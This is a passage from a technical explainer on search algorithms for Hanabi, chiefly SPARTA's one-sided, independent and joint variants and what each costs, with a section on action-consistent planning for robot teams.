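and otherwise plays *a*_BP, the blueprint's move. Lerer and colleagues set ε to 0.05 points. If the blueprint's move in the example is to discard, a gain of 1/7 clears the threshold.

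In their tests, pruning and the threshold together cut the number of rollouts per turn by a factor of ten. The threshold also raised the average score even when they used many rollouts, when noise should matter little. They suggest that the blueprint's moves may leave Alice in positions where later searches can improve her play more, which her rollouts do not account for.

SPARTA looks only one move ahead, so its rollouts assume that Alice will follow the blueprint from her next turn onwards, although she will search again. Her estimates are therefore too low on average early in the game. Lerer and colleagues found that the predicted final score starts at the blueprint's average and rises steadily as she searches on more turns. Looking further ahead should give better moves, but the number of continuations grows quickly because each newly drawn card could be any of up to 25 types.

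### What exact beliefs cost

Alice's belief is exact because she knows Bob's policy, he never departs from it, and there are few enough possible hands to check one by one. To check a hand, she runs the blueprint from Bob's side. If the blueprint is a neural network with a memory, that memory depends on which hand Bob has been looking at throughout the game, so SPARTA has to keep a separate record of it for each possible hand.

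The upper limit of 25⁵ hands, or nearly 10 million, includes impossible ones, such as any hand with two red 5s. A full deck allows only 8,964,050 hands.

Hints quickly shorten the list of hands Alice could hold. If Bob tells her that two of her five cards are red, each of those is one of five red types, and each of the other three is one of 20 non-red types. At most 5² × 20³ = 200,000 hands remain, even before Alice considers why Bob gave the hint. The list grows again when she plays or discards, because her new card could be almost any type.

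Lerer and colleagues counted about 2 million evaluations of the blueprint per game for belief updates, as many as in 40,000 simulated games. The search needs about 150,000 rollouts per game, so rollouts account for most of the computation in standard Hanabi. When SmartBot, the hand-written program that averages 22.99 points, is the blueprint, a game takes about two hours on one processor core.

Larger hands make exact beliefs much more expensive. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, tested SPARTA on variants of two-player Hanabi, training a separate network as the blueprint for each. They used five processor cores, one graphics processor and 64 gigabytes of memory, and averaged the scores over 5,000 games:

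| Cards per hand | Upper limit on hands | Blueprint's score | Score with exact search | Time per game with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,765,625 | 24.08 ± 0.01 | 24.52 ± 0.01 | 215 seconds |
| 6 | 244,140,625 | 24.57 ± 0.01 | 24.82 ± 0.01 | 1,747 seconds |
| 7 | 6,103,515,625 | 23.67 ± 0.02 | Ran out of memory | None |

The figures after ± are standard errors. Six-card hands make the game easier because a hint gives information about more cards on average. To keep the seven-card game from becoming too easy, Hu and colleagues cut the hint tokens from eight to four.

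The upper limit grows 25-fold with each extra card. The time grew only eightfold from five cards to six, but at seven cards the computer could no longer store the possible hands and the network's memory for each one. A learned belief model does not need to list the possible hands, but its beliefs are only approximate.

### A limit on how much search can lose

Lerer and colleagues proved that search cannot lower the team's average score by more than a certain amount, which shrinks as the number of rollouts grows:

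*V*(search) − *V*(blueprint) ≥ −2*T*Δ|*A*| / √*N*.

*T* is the maximum number of moves in the game, Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, |*A*| is the number of moves to choose from, and *N* is the number of rollouts per decision. The theorem also covers joint search if the players' beliefs are exact. The proof has four steps.

1. Take a single decision. Let *c* be the move with the highest estimate and *d* the blueprint's move, and write *Q̂* for an estimate and *Q* for the true value. Then
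   *Q*(*c*) − *Q*(*d*) = [*Q*(*c*) − *Q̂*(*c*)] + [*Q̂*(*c*) − *Q̂*(*d*)] + [*Q̂*(*d*) − *Q*(*d*)].
   The middle bracket cannot be negative, because *c* has the highest estimate. The other two brackets are estimation errors. Alice therefore loses at most twice the largest error among her estimates.
2. Each estimate is the average of *N*/|*A*| independent rollouts, and each rollout's score lies within a range of width Δ. A standard result on averages of bounded random quantities implies that the largest error over all |*A*| moves is, on average, at most (Δ/2) · √(|*A*|/*N*) · √(2 ln(2|*A*|)). Alice's expected loss on this decision is at most double that.
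3. The logarithm of any number is smaller than the number itself, so ln(2|*A*|) can be replaced by 2|*A*|. This gives a simpler but looser limit of 2Δ|*A*|/√*N* per decision.
4. Now compare a team that searches for the first *t* moves and then follows the blueprint with a team that searches for one move more. They differ in a single decision, so the second team's average is lower by at most the limit in step 3. Starting from the blueprint and adding one searched move at a time, up to *T* moves, multiplies this limit by *T*.

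Step 2 depends on exact beliefs because the average of the rollouts approaches the true value only if Alice draws hands with the right probabilities. The 0.05 threshold does not weaken the result, because the middle bracket in step 1 is at least 0.05 when Alice leaves the blueprint, and she loses nothing when she follows it. The proof as written does not cover pruning, because it assumes the same number of rollouts for every move.

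For Hanabi, Δ is 25 and |*A*| is 20. Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*, proved that a game can last at most 89 turns and a perfect game at most 71. Their trained programs averaged 64.1 turns in a simplified version where players see their own cards. With a typical length of 60 turns in place of the maximum, and 10,000 rollouts per decision, the limit is

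2 × 60 × 25 × 20 / √10,000 = 600 points,

in a game where no team can lose more than 25. Counting only Alice's 30 or so decisions and using the tighter formula from step 2 brings this down to about 90 points, which is still no use as a forecast. Getting the original limit down to a single point would take 3.6 billion rollouts per decision.

The limit is loose because the proof allows each rollout to vary over the full 25 points and adds up the worst expected loss from every decision. The theorem shows that the possible loss shrinks towards zero as rollouts increase, for any blueprint. It does not guarantee any gain, so the evidence that one-sided search improves play has to come from experiments.

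### How much one searching player gains

The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, with standard errors. SAD (Simplified Action Decoder) was the best learned program when Lerer and colleagues published their method, and DQN is a simpler network that they trained. The last row comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained a larger network for 72 hours.

| Blueprint | Neither player searches | One player searches | Perfect games |
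|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 ± 0.001 | 24.21 ± 0.002 | 29.6% → 59.1% |
| DQN | 23.45 ± 0.01 | 24.30 ± 0.02 | 46.8% → 63.5% |
| SAD | 24.08 ± 0.01 | 24.53 ± 0.01 | 56.1% → 71.1% |
| Larger network | 24.42 ± 0.01 | 24.66 ± 0.01 | Not given |

These gains are far too large to be due to chance. SAD's gain of 0.45 points, for example, is about 30 times its standard error. With one player searching, SmartBot scored higher than every learned program of the time, and Facebook AI reported that a single processor core was enough to do this. Experienced players told Lerer and colleagues that top human pairs might play 60% to 70% of their games perfectly, but no reliable statistics exist.

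Search adds less as the blueprint improves. It raised SmartBot's average score by 1.22 points and the larger network's by 0.24. This is partly because a better blueprint leaves fewer points to gain, but search also recovered a smaller share of those points. It recovered 61% of the 2.01 points between SmartBot's average and the maximum, compared with 41% of the larger network's gap.

A very weak blueprint gains the most from search, but search cannot make up for its faults, because Bob continues to play the weak policy and Alice's rollouts assume that she will return to it on her next turn. Hu and colleagues also tested a snapshot of a network taken one hour into its 20 hours of training. It averaged 15.38 points, and exact search raised the average to 19.53, still well below SmartBot's score without search.

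Search also helps larger teams. Lerer and colleagues let one player search while everyone else kept to the blueprint, and compared SAD with a hand-written program called WTFWThat that uses hat-coding:

| Players | SAD alone | SAD, one player searching | Hat-coding alone | Hat-coding, one player searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.08 ± 0.01 | 24.53 ± 0.01 | 19.45 ± 0.001 | 22.78 ± 0.02 |
| 3 | 23.99 ± 0.01 | 24.61 ± 0.01 | 24.20 ± 0.01 | 24.83 ± 0.006 |
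| 4 | 23.81 ± 0.01 | 24.49 ± 0.01 | 24.83 ± 0.01 | 24.96 ± 0.003 |
| 5 | 23.01 ± 0.01 | 23.91 ± 0.01 | 24.89 ± 0.00 | 24.94 ± 0.004 |

Hat-coding takes its name from puzzles in which people must guess the colour of their own hats. Suppose the players have numbered eight possible instructions, such as "play your first card", from 0 to 7, and have agreed on a rule for which instruction suits a given hand. In a three-player game, Alice sees that Bob should get instruction 3 and Carol instruction 6. She adds the numbers, divides by 8 and gives the hint that stands for the remainder, which is 1. Bob can see Carol's cards, so he knows that her number is 6. He subtracts 6 from 1 and adds 8 because the result is negative, which gives him 3. Carol can see Bob's cards, so she subtracts 3 from 1 and adds 8 to get 6.

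One hint has now instructed both of them, and with five players it would instruct four. With two players, a hint can instruct only one person, which probably explains the method's poor score there. Lerer and colleagues consider the method somewhat against the spirit of the game, because the literal meaning of a hint doesn't matter.

Having one player search raised even this program's share of perfect games from 49.1% to 85.9% with three players and from 87.2% to 96.4% with four. With five players, its average score was already within 0.11 points of the maximum, so search could add little.

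Sokota and colleagues later added a single searcher to a stronger learned blueprint, using learned beliefs instead of exact ones. This raised the average score from 24.454 to 24.614 with two players and from 23.485 to 24.008 with five. In four- and five-player games, the hat-coding program with one searcher still scores higher than their program does when everyone searches (24.852 and 24.410).

### Storing part of the gain in a network

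SPARTA has to repeat its computation in every game. To keep some of the benefit without repeating it, Lerer and colleagues trained a neural network, CloneBot, to imitate the searching player.

They recorded 1.3 million games in which one player searched with SmartBot as the blueprint. For each of that player's decisions, the network received the player's action-observation history and had to output a probability for each move. Training adjusted the network to maximise

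Σₐ π(*a*) · *Q*(*a*),

where π(*a*) is the probability that the network gives to move *a* and *Q*(*a*) is the value that search estimated for it.

This objective worked better than two more obvious ones. A network trained to copy the searcher's exact choice must distinguish between moves of nearly equal value. If search rates three moves at 20.01, 20.00 and 15, the second is almost as good as the first, but a copying objective penalises choosing it as heavily as choosing the third. A network trained to predict the value of every move uses much of its capacity on moves that no sensible player would make.

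CloneBot also receives SmartBot's move for the current situation as an input, which Lerer and colleagues found crucial. They think it lets the network fall back on that move when a hand-written rule is hard to learn.

CloneBot averages 23.32 ± 0.001 points without any search during play, 0.33 more than SmartBot. That gain is about 27% of what one-sided search adds to SmartBot. If each recorded game took the usual two core-hours, generating the training data alone took 2.6 million core-hours. Once trained, CloneBot chooses each move by running SmartBot and a small network just once each.

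CloneBot is a complete policy, so it can serve as the blueprint for another round of search. With one player searching, its average score rises to 24.37 ± 0.02, which is 0.16 points higher than with SmartBot as the blueprint. It is also 0.07 points higher than the 24.30 that search reaches from DQN, although DQN scores higher than CloneBot without search. The 0.07-point difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which is some evidence that the blueprint that scores higher without search does not always score higher with it.

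In principle, a team could repeat this cycle of searching and imitating many times. Bob, who never searches, would gain some of the searcher's improvements through each new network, which would also include gains from more than one move ahead. Lerer and colleagues caution that the cycle is not guaranteed to reach the best joint policy, even if the networks imitated perfectly.

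## What goes wrong when every player searches alone at the same time?

One-sided search does not change how Bob plays. In independent search, he also searches on his own turns, which takes only about twice the computation. But in Hanabi, teams that used independent search without other changes scored lower than teams with one searcher, because each player misread the other's moves.

### How two good searches produce a bad move

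In the earlier example, Alice's hand is X, Y or Z with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under the blueprint, Bob gives a particular hint if he sees X or Z and discards if he sees Y. When Alice hears the hint, she rules out Y, and playing a card then looks 1/7 of a point better than discarding.

Now suppose Bob searches too. The hint is also literally true of Y, and his rollouts show that with Y it scores more than the discard. He therefore gives the hint whichever hand he sees. It no longer tells Alice anything, so her belief should stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If playing the card costs 2 points with Y, as it does with Z, its real advantage over discarding is

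0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.5.

Alice still calculates +1/7 for playing the card, so she plays it, and the team loses half a point on average. More rollouts would make her more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

Bob's choice was also sensible, given what he assumed. Suppose that under the blueprint Alice discards after the hint, and that hinting with Y is then worth half a point more than Bob's discard. The table compares the four possible teams, averaged over all three hands.

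| Who searches | What happens | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both follow the blueprint | 0 |
| Alice | She plays after the hint, which Bob gives only for X and Z | 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.10 |
| Bob | He hints for Y as well, and Alice discards | 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.15 |
| Both | Bob always hints and Alice always plays | 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.35 |

Bob can cause harm even if he leaves the blueprint only some of the time. His search also depends on what he believes about his own cards, so he may hint for Y in some games and not in others. If he does so with probability *q*, playing is worth (0.1 − 0.6*q*)/(0.7 + 0.3*q*) points more than discarding, so playing is worse than discarding when *q* exceeds 1/6.

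The damage can also continue after the move. If Alice really holds Y, she has given the true hand a probability of 0, and Bayes' theorem can't raise it because it only multiplies. Suppose Bob's next hint is true only of Y. It rules out X and Z, leaving Alice with no possible hands. The sum *C* that she should divide by is then 0, so her belief is undefined. Lerer and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried independent search with SPARTA.

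### Which step of the proof fails

When every player searches independently, the proof that limits how much search can lose fails at step 2, which requires exact beliefs. In the example, Alice's estimate settles at 1/7, but the true value is −1/2. Running more rollouts does not remove this error of 0.64 points.

Step 4 fails for the same reason. It adds up the possible losses from successive decisions by averaging Alice's values over the situations the team actually reaches. This works only if her belief reflects how the team has played so far, including the moves Bob chose by searching.

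### How much it costs in Hanabi

Lerer and colleagues had each player allow for some uncertainty about the partner's strategy, to keep the player from ruling out every possible hand. A simple version keeps a small weight on every hand the blueprint would rule out. With a weight of 10% on Y, the apparent advantage of playing in the example drops from 0.14 points to 0.05, and with 20% it becomes slightly negative. However, Alice then learns less from Bob's hint when he did follow the blueprint.

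They also varied the threshold for leaving the blueprint. In one-sided search a departure for a tiny gain is harmless, since Bob's misreading of it already counts in Alice's rollouts. When both players search, every departure also corrupts the partner's belief, so it should bring a substantial gain. These are the average scores with SmartBot as the blueprint:

| Threshold for leaving the blueprint | Uncertainty 0.05 | Uncertainty 0.1 | Uncertainty 0.2 |
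|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.41 | 14.22 | 13.69 |
| 0.1 points | 23.62 | 23.48 | 22.41 |
| 0.2 points | 24.18 | 24.12 | 23.57 |
| 0.5 points | 24.02 | 24.01 | 23.83 |

SmartBot averages 22.99 without search and 24.21 when one player searches. When every player searches independently without a threshold, the team scores more than 8 points lower than it does without search. This is probably because many moves have nearly equal value, so noise in the rollouts often makes a player deviate from the blueprint for no real gain, and each time the partner draws a false conclusion.

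A threshold of 0.2 recovers almost all of the lost score. But the best of the twelve settings, at 24.18, only comes within 0.03 points of one-sided search, even though both players now search. That score may be slightly high, because the table has no standard errors and picking the best of twelve results tends to overstate it.

Learned beliefs have the same weakness. Hu and colleagues train their belief model on games in which everyone follows the blueprint, so its beliefs are inaccurate when a partner searches. They tested this in the standard game with a threshold of 0.05. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a similar test with a weaker blueprint, a network that imitates players on a public website.

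| Blueprint | Neither player searches | One player searches | Both search independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained by playing with itself | 24.08 ± 0.01 | 24.48 ± 0.01 | 24.34 ± 0.02 |
| Network trained to imitate people | 19.72 ± 0.10 | 22.78 ± 0.03 | 19.98 ± 0.04 |

With the stronger blueprint, adding a second searcher lowers the score by 0.14 points, about six standard errors, and the team keeps roughly two-thirds of the gain from one-sided search. With the imitating network, the team loses nearly all of that gain. Search probably changes more moves when the blueprint is weak, which leaves the partner's beliefs further from the truth. In the same study, the loss disappears when both searchers stay close to the blueprint.

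### Robots that hold different data

Players can also fail to coordinate even when they know exactly how their partners choose. Many planners for robot teams have each robot calculate the best joint action and then carry out its own part. If all the robots have the same data, they calculate the same joint action. In practice, they often can't share every camera image or sensor reading, so their beliefs differ.

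*Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (Kundu, Shimron and colleagues, 2024) shows how players who search alone can choose conflicting actions. For example, two robots are heading for the same narrow gap, and each plans for both of them using its own data. Robot 1 concludes that it should go and robot 2 should wait, while robot 2 concludes the opposite. Each robot follows its own plan, so both go and collide, although neither plan had both going.

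Their remedy has each robot check whether the other will choose the same joint action. Robot 1 works as follows:

1. It finds the best joint action given its own data.
2. It goes through every set of observations that robot 2 might have, and works out which joint action robot 2 would choose in each case.
3. It goes through every set of observations that robot 2 might think robot 1 has, and works out what robot 1 would choose in each case.

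If the check gives the same joint action every time, robot 1 acts without sending anything. Otherwise the robots share some data and repeat the check.

Kundu and colleagues simulated two robots looking for disaster victims on a grid for 200 steps, with sensors that were wrong 25% of the time. Robots that never communicated chose different joint actions at 86.5% to 90% of the steps. Robots that shared everything always agreed and sent 400 messages. Robots that used the check also always agreed, but sent 238 to 250 messages. The check took 13 to 18 seconds of computation per run, compared with just over one second for full sharing.

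Full sharing works only while the robots can communicate. When the simulation blocked messages at 30 of the steps, the robots that relied on full sharing disagreed about 21 times.

The method did less well on data from real robots mapping a building. Robots can't list every possible camera observation, so they used a relaxed check that sampled some observations and accepted a high enough probability of agreement. Over 30 runs, robots that shared nothing disagreed in 38% of planning sessions. The strictest setting reduced this to 24% while sending 18% less data than full sharing. It kept 54% of full sharing's performance gain as measured by one robot's belief, and 34% as measured by the other's.

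### Agreeing on the best action

Two robots can also agree on the wrong joint action, so Shimron and Indelman (2025) distinguish two properties in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*. A team is *action-consistent* if all its members select the same joint action, and *optimally action-consistent* if that action is also the best one given all members' observations.

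In their example, two robots looking for fires can each move right or down, and they want to observe the cell they are less sure about. Each has already taken one reading of the right-hand cell, got "empty", and not shared it. For illustration, suppose the chance of fire before the readings is 20% in the right-hand cell and 95% in the lower one, and a reading is correct 75% of the time. One "empty" reading lowers the chance on the right to 7.7%, which is still less certain than 95%, so each robot wants both of them to go right. The two readings together lower it to 2.7%, which makes the lower cell the less certain one. The robots therefore agree to go right, but they would both go down if they had shared their readings.

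In Shimron and Indelman's method, each robot considers what the other might have seen. A robot that has read "empty" calculates a 71% chance that its partner has too. If both have read "empty", going down is best, and the partner can work this out the same way, so both can go down without exchanging a message.

The guarantee is a probability that a robot calculates from its own history *h* for a joint action *a*:

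P(*a* is best given all the data | *h*) × P(the partner also selects *a* | *h*).

If both factors equal 1, the team is certain to be optimally action-consistent. Otherwise the product is only approximate, because it treats the two events as independent when both depend on what the partner has seen. In the fire example, the two events occur in exactly the same cases, so the true probability is 71%, but the formula gives 51%. The formula can also give too high a probability, since two events that each have a 70% chance may occur together only 40% of the time.

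The method has two triggers for communication:

- **Doubt about the best action.** The robot picks the joint action that is most likely to be best. If its probability is not above 1 − ε, for a chosen ε, the robot communicates.
- **Value of the missing data.** Even when the choice is settled, the partner's data may improve the result, for instance by leaving the robot with a better map. The robot estimates how far the action's expected value with all the data differs from its value with the robot's own data, as a fraction of the latter. It communicates if this exceeds a chosen δ. (The formal definition has the inequality the other way round, but the experiments use this version.)

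Shimron and Indelman tested the method in simulation on a 4 × 4 grid, with two unshared readings per robot and four planning sessions per run. The table gives results over 75 runs with ε = 0.8. The scores measure how much uncertainty about the fires remains given all the data, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Sessions with disagreement | Communication, relative to full sharing | Score |
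|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 0% | 100% | −7.44 ± 0.40 |
| Share nothing | 50% | 0% | −7.57 ± 0.49 |
| Check agreement only | 25% | 12.5% | −7.55 ± 0.46 |
| Check agreement and optimality, δ = 0.1 | 25% | 12.5% | −7.45 ± 0.42 |
| Check agreement and optimality, δ = 0.05 | 25% | 62.5% | −7.42 ± 0.39 |

The new method scores close to full sharing with an eighth of the communication. But the scores all differ by at most 0.15, while the spread within each row is about 0.4, so the evidence for a better score is weak. The robots still disagreed in a quarter of the sessions, no less often than with the simpler check. With ε = 0.8, a robot goes ahead with any joint action that has more than a 20% chance of being the best.

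Teams can also plan in advance for unreliable communication. The framework of Al-Husseini and colleagues covers messages that arrive late, get lost or carry a cost.

The computation needed to check a partner's reasoning grows quickly with the amount of unshared information. A robot has to combine everything its partner might have seen with everything the partner might think the robot has seen. If each has two unshared yes-or-no readings, there are 16 combinations, and if each has ten, there are more than a million. Hanabi players face the same calculation over millions of possible hands, and the rules don't let them send a message instead.

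## How does joint search keep every player's beliefs correct, and what does it cost?

Independent search fails because each player interprets the other's moves using a policy the other no longer follows. In the joint version of SPARTA, Lerer and colleagues remove this error by having the players agree before the game on the search procedure as well as the blueprint. After Bob moves, Alice reruns his search for each hand she might hold, instead of consulting the blueprint, and keeps only the hands for which the search chooses the move he made.

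Joint search corrects the mistake in the earlier example, where Alice holds X, Y or Z and Bob's search chooses the hint whichever hand he sees. When Alice reruns his search for all three hands, it chooses the hint each time, so she can't rule out any of them and her belief stays at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. She can see that playing a card is half a point worse than discarding, so she discards. The team gains 0.15 points on average over the blueprint, whereas independent search lost 0.35. Because her belief is exact, the limit on how much search can lose applies again.

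### Rerunning a partner's search

Facebook AI describes the first three turns of a two-player game roughly as follows:

1. Alice knows from the rules how likely each of her possible hands is. She searches and makes move A.
2. Bob goes through every hand he might be holding. For each one he runs the search Alice would have run if she had seen that hand, and he drops the hand if the result is not A. Lerer and colleagues call this loop range-search. Bob then searches with the hands that remain and makes move B.
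3. Alice goes through every hand she might be holding and runs Bob's search for each. His search started from his belief about his own cards, which he got from the range-search in step 2. Alice therefore has to repeat that range-search, although she can see exactly what he holds.

In the third step, every player, including the one who moved, runs range-search on each searched move, so they all end up with the same list. Alice has to do this even though she knows her own history and why she chose A, because Bob's next move depends on what he thinks her history might have been. Suppose Bob holds hand P, and the public information also allows hand Q, in which his first card is playable. Bob still considers Q possible, and may play that card, only if Alice's search would also have chosen A for Q. Otherwise he has ruled Q out. Alice cannot tell which without searching as if she had seen Q.

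The repetitions also have to be exact. Search scores moves by random rollouts, so when two moves are close in value, different draws can lead to different choices. In the earlier example, about one search in four chooses the discard after 100 rollouts, although playing is better. If Alice and Bob each made their own random draws, their searches would disagree more than a third of the time (2 × ¼ × ¾), and Bob could then rule out the hand he really holds. The players therefore agree on a random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, so that every repetition makes the same draws as the original search.

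Each repetition also needs to start from the right belief. If Bob asks what Alice would have done if she had seen hand Q, he has to know what she would have believed about her own cards. In two-player Hanabi, the players can store the public belief as two lists, one of the hands Alice might hold and one of the hands Bob might hold. To get Alice's belief for a given hand of Bob's, they subtract that hand's cards from the card counts in her list.

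The lists can stay separate because Alice chooses her move based on Bob's cards and the public information, not her own cards. Her move can therefore rule out hands only in Bob's list. This requires storing two lists of about 9 million hands each, instead of a single list of about 80 trillion pairs of hands.

### A limit on the size of the range

Each search in joint SPARTA looks one move ahead and assumes that everyone follows the blueprint afterwards, as in one-sided SPARTA. The additional computation comes from repeating the search. One-sided search takes about 150,000 rollouts per game, or roughly 5,000 for each of the searcher's 30 or so turns. Repeating a search of that size for all 9 million hands that Bob might hold at the start would take about 45 billion rollouts for a single move, which is 300,000 times what one-sided search uses in a whole game.

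The players therefore agree in advance on the largest range they are willing to search. If the range of the player to move exceeds this limit, that player follows the blueprint. Nobody has to announce this, because everyone can count the range from public information. To interpret a blueprint move, the others only need to run the blueprint once for each hand, without any rollouts.

Under this rule alone, neither player could search until hints had narrowed their ranges, which are close to their maximum size when the game starts. Lerer and colleagues point out that a team with such a limit might search on fewer turns than a team with one searcher, which searches on half of its turns.

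### Searching first and interpreting later

Alice's own search on turn 1 is cheap, because she runs it only for the hand she sees. The others face the expensive part when they interpret her move, and they can put that off. Later hints, plays and discards reveal more about what Bob was holding on turn 1, so the list of hands to check becomes shorter. Lerer and colleagues call this a retrospective belief update. The players follow four rules:

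- They keep a queue of searched moves for which nobody has yet run range-search.
- If the queue is empty, the player to move may search.
- If it is not empty, only the player who made the moves in it may search, and everyone else follows the blueprint.
- After each move, everyone recounts the hands that are still possible for the oldest move in the queue. If the number is within the limit, they all run range-search for that move, delete it from the queue and check the next one.

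A player whose moves are in the queue can safely keep searching. Her partners have followed the blueprint since she began, so her belief about her own cards is exact. Her partners cannot search because they do not yet know what her moves imply about their cards. Clearing the queue in order also saves work, because when the players rule out a hand for turn 1, they can drop it from their lists for later turns too.

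Lerer and colleagues give an example in which Alice's first move is a hint that cuts Bob's possible hands from nearly 10 million to 100,000. This figure is realistic, since a hint that points out two cards leaves at most 200,000 hands and one that points out three leaves at most 50,000. The table continues the example for five turns with an agreed limit of 100,000, using made-up moves after the first.

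| Turn | Player | May the player search? | Move | Range of the moves in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Yes, the queue is empty | Gives Bob a hint | Falls from nearly 10 million to 100,000, so everyone runs range-search and the queue empties |
| 2 | Bob | Yes, the queue is empty | Plays a card | Nearly 10 million, because Alice has had no hints |
| 3 | Alice | No, Bob's move is in the queue | Discards a card, as the blueprint prescribes | At most 25⁴ = 390,625, because everyone has now seen one of her five cards |
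| 4 | Bob | Yes, the move in the queue is his | Names a rank that matches three of Alice's cards, including her new one | At most 5² × 20² = 10,000 for turn 2 and 5³ × 20² = 50,000 for turn 4, so the queue empties |
| 5 | Alice | Yes, the queue is empty | | |

The players searched on four of the five turns, even though the range was above the limit when they searched on turns 1 and 2. With a lower limit of 10,000, Bob would have had to follow the blueprint on turn 2. Alice could then have searched again on turn 3, whether or not Bob's card had narrowed the range enough to clear the queue.

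A limit of 100,000 hands would require a great deal of computation. Rerunning a search of 5,000 rollouts for each hand takes 500 million rollouts, more than Lerer and colleagues used for whole games at the highest limit they tested.

If the limit is zero, joint search becomes one-sided search. Alice searches on turn 1 and her move enters the queue. The move never leaves the queue because Bob's real hand is always among the possible ones, so the range for that move never falls below one. Alice is therefore the only player who may search for the rest of the game, and nobody runs range-search. With any higher limit, at least one player can search at any point in the game, and sometimes both can.

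### The price of each further gain

Lerer and colleagues measured the effect of the limit in two-player Hanabi, using SmartBot as the blueprint. SmartBot averages 22.99 points without search. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Limit on the range | Turns with search | Rollouts per game | Average score | Rollouts relative to one-sided search | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
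| 0 (one-sided) | 50.0% | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 24.21 ± 0.002 | 1 | |
| 80 | 56.2% | 3.0 × 10⁶ | 24.30 ± 0.02 | 20 | 0.09 |
| 400 | 65.1% | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 24.40 ± 0.02 | 87 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 77.2% | 5.2 × 10⁷ | 24.46 ± 0.01 | 350 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 86.0% | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 24.48 ± 0.01 | 1,200 | 0.02 |

The first 0.09 points take 20 times as many rollouts as one-sided search, and the full 0.27 points take 1,200 times as many. Another way to see this is the number of extra rollouts per game for each hundredth of a point:

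- One-sided search gains 1.22 points over SmartBot, at about 1,200 rollouts per hundredth.
- Raising the limit from 0 to 80 takes about 320,000 rollouts per hundredth.
- Going from 80 to 400 takes about 1 million.
- Going from 400 to 2,000 takes about 6.5 million.
- Going from 2,000 to 10,000 takes about 64 million.

The last step may not be a gain, since its difference of 0.02 is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The differences for the earlier steps are all at least 2.5 times their standard errors. A limit of 2,000 therefore gives nearly all of the measured benefit with less than a third of the rollouts required at the highest limit.

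The team's gain grows more slowly than the number of turns it searches on. At the highest limit, the team searches on 1.7 times as many turns as with one searcher, but its total gain over SmartBot is only 1.2 times as large. The first searcher already prevents much of what would go wrong, including some of the harm from Bob's weaker moves, because she anticipates those moves in her rollouts.

Correct beliefs still help when both players search. Independent search with the same blueprint scored at most 24.18 points. Joint search scored 0.12 points higher even with a limit of 80, and 0.30 higher with a limit of 10,000.

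### Rollouts, core-hours and seconds

Lerer and colleagues report about 2 core-hours per game for one-sided search with SmartBot and 90 core-hours for joint search with a limit of 10,000. Joint search therefore uses 45 times as much processor time, a much smaller gap than the 1,200-fold difference in rollouts. These figures imply about 48 milliseconds of processor time per rollout in one-sided search and 1.8 milliseconds in joint search.

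They give no reason for this difference. Belief updates do not account for it. These updates take as many evaluations of the blueprint as 40,000 simulated games, and adding them to the rollouts on both sides of the comparison only lowers the ratio from 1,200 to about 950. Joint search therefore takes about a thousand times as many simulated games, but not a thousand times as much computing.

Joint search takes enough compute to limit what researchers can measure. If a game takes 90 core-hours, 2,000 games take 180,000. The standard errors in the table are 5 to 10 times larger for joint search than for one-sided search, which suggests that the joint scores come from 25 to 100 times fewer games.

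*The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) later reported times for both methods on another blueprint, a neural network that averages 24.23 points. Exact one-sided SPARTA took 3 seconds per move and joint SPARTA took 450 seconds, a ratio of 150. The blueprints differ between the two comparisons, so the ratios need not match. In both, joint search increases computation by well over the factor of two that independent search needs.

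### What joint search adds to stronger blueprints

SmartBot leaves more room for improvement than the best learned blueprints. The table shows how many points each kind of search adds for SmartBot and four other cases. The first three rows come from Lerer and colleagues, who used a limit of 2,000. The last two come from *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, which repeated the comparison over 2,000 games per score, in the standard game and in a harder version with two hint tokens instead of eight.

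| Blueprint | Gain from one-sided search | Further gain from joint search | Average with joint search | Perfect games, one-sided → joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 1.22 | 0.25 | 24.46 ± 0.01 | 59.1% → 64.8% |
| DQN | 0.85 | 0.19 | 24.49 ± 0.02 | 63.5% → 67.7% |
| SAD | 0.45 | 0.08 | 24.61 ± 0.01 | 71.1% → 75.5% |
| 2021 network, standard game | 0.34 | 0.04 | 24.61 ± 0.02 | 73.9% → 75.5% |
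| 2021 network, two hint tokens | 0.61 | 0.07 | 23.67 ± 0.03 | 25.9% → 26.9% |

With SAD as the blueprint, joint search raised the average score from 24.53 to 24.61, the best two-player result at the time. The 0.08-point gain is more than five standard errors, and the share of perfect games rose by 4.4 percentage points. In all three comparisons by Lerer and colleagues, the second searcher adds about a fifth as much as the first.

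The 2021 results are less clear. Joint search added 0.04 points in the standard game and 0.07 with two hint tokens, about a tenth of the gain from one-sided search. Both gains are smaller than two standard errors. The researchers also chose the limit on the range so that joint SPARTA would take about as long per game as the rival method they were testing, and a different limit might have changed the gain. Together, the two studies support a small benefit from joint search over a strong blueprint, between a few hundredths and a tenth of a point.

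### Why more players make it harder

Lerer and colleagues tested one-sided search with up to five players but joint search only with two. The computation that joint search needs grows quickly with team size because each player sees more cards, and the range of the player to move covers everything that player might be seeing.

With three players, Alice sees both Bob's and Carol's hands. Bob also sees Carol's cards, so to interpret Alice's move he would only have to consider his own possible hands. But Carol has to predict what Bob will do, and she doesn't know her own cards. For every hand she might hold, she needs to work out what Bob would conclude by considering every hand he might think he holds. The players therefore have to rerun Alice's search for every combination of Bob's and Carol's hands.

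According to Bard and colleagues, each player holds five cards in games with two or three players and four cards in games with four or five. With 25 card types, this gives the following upper limits.

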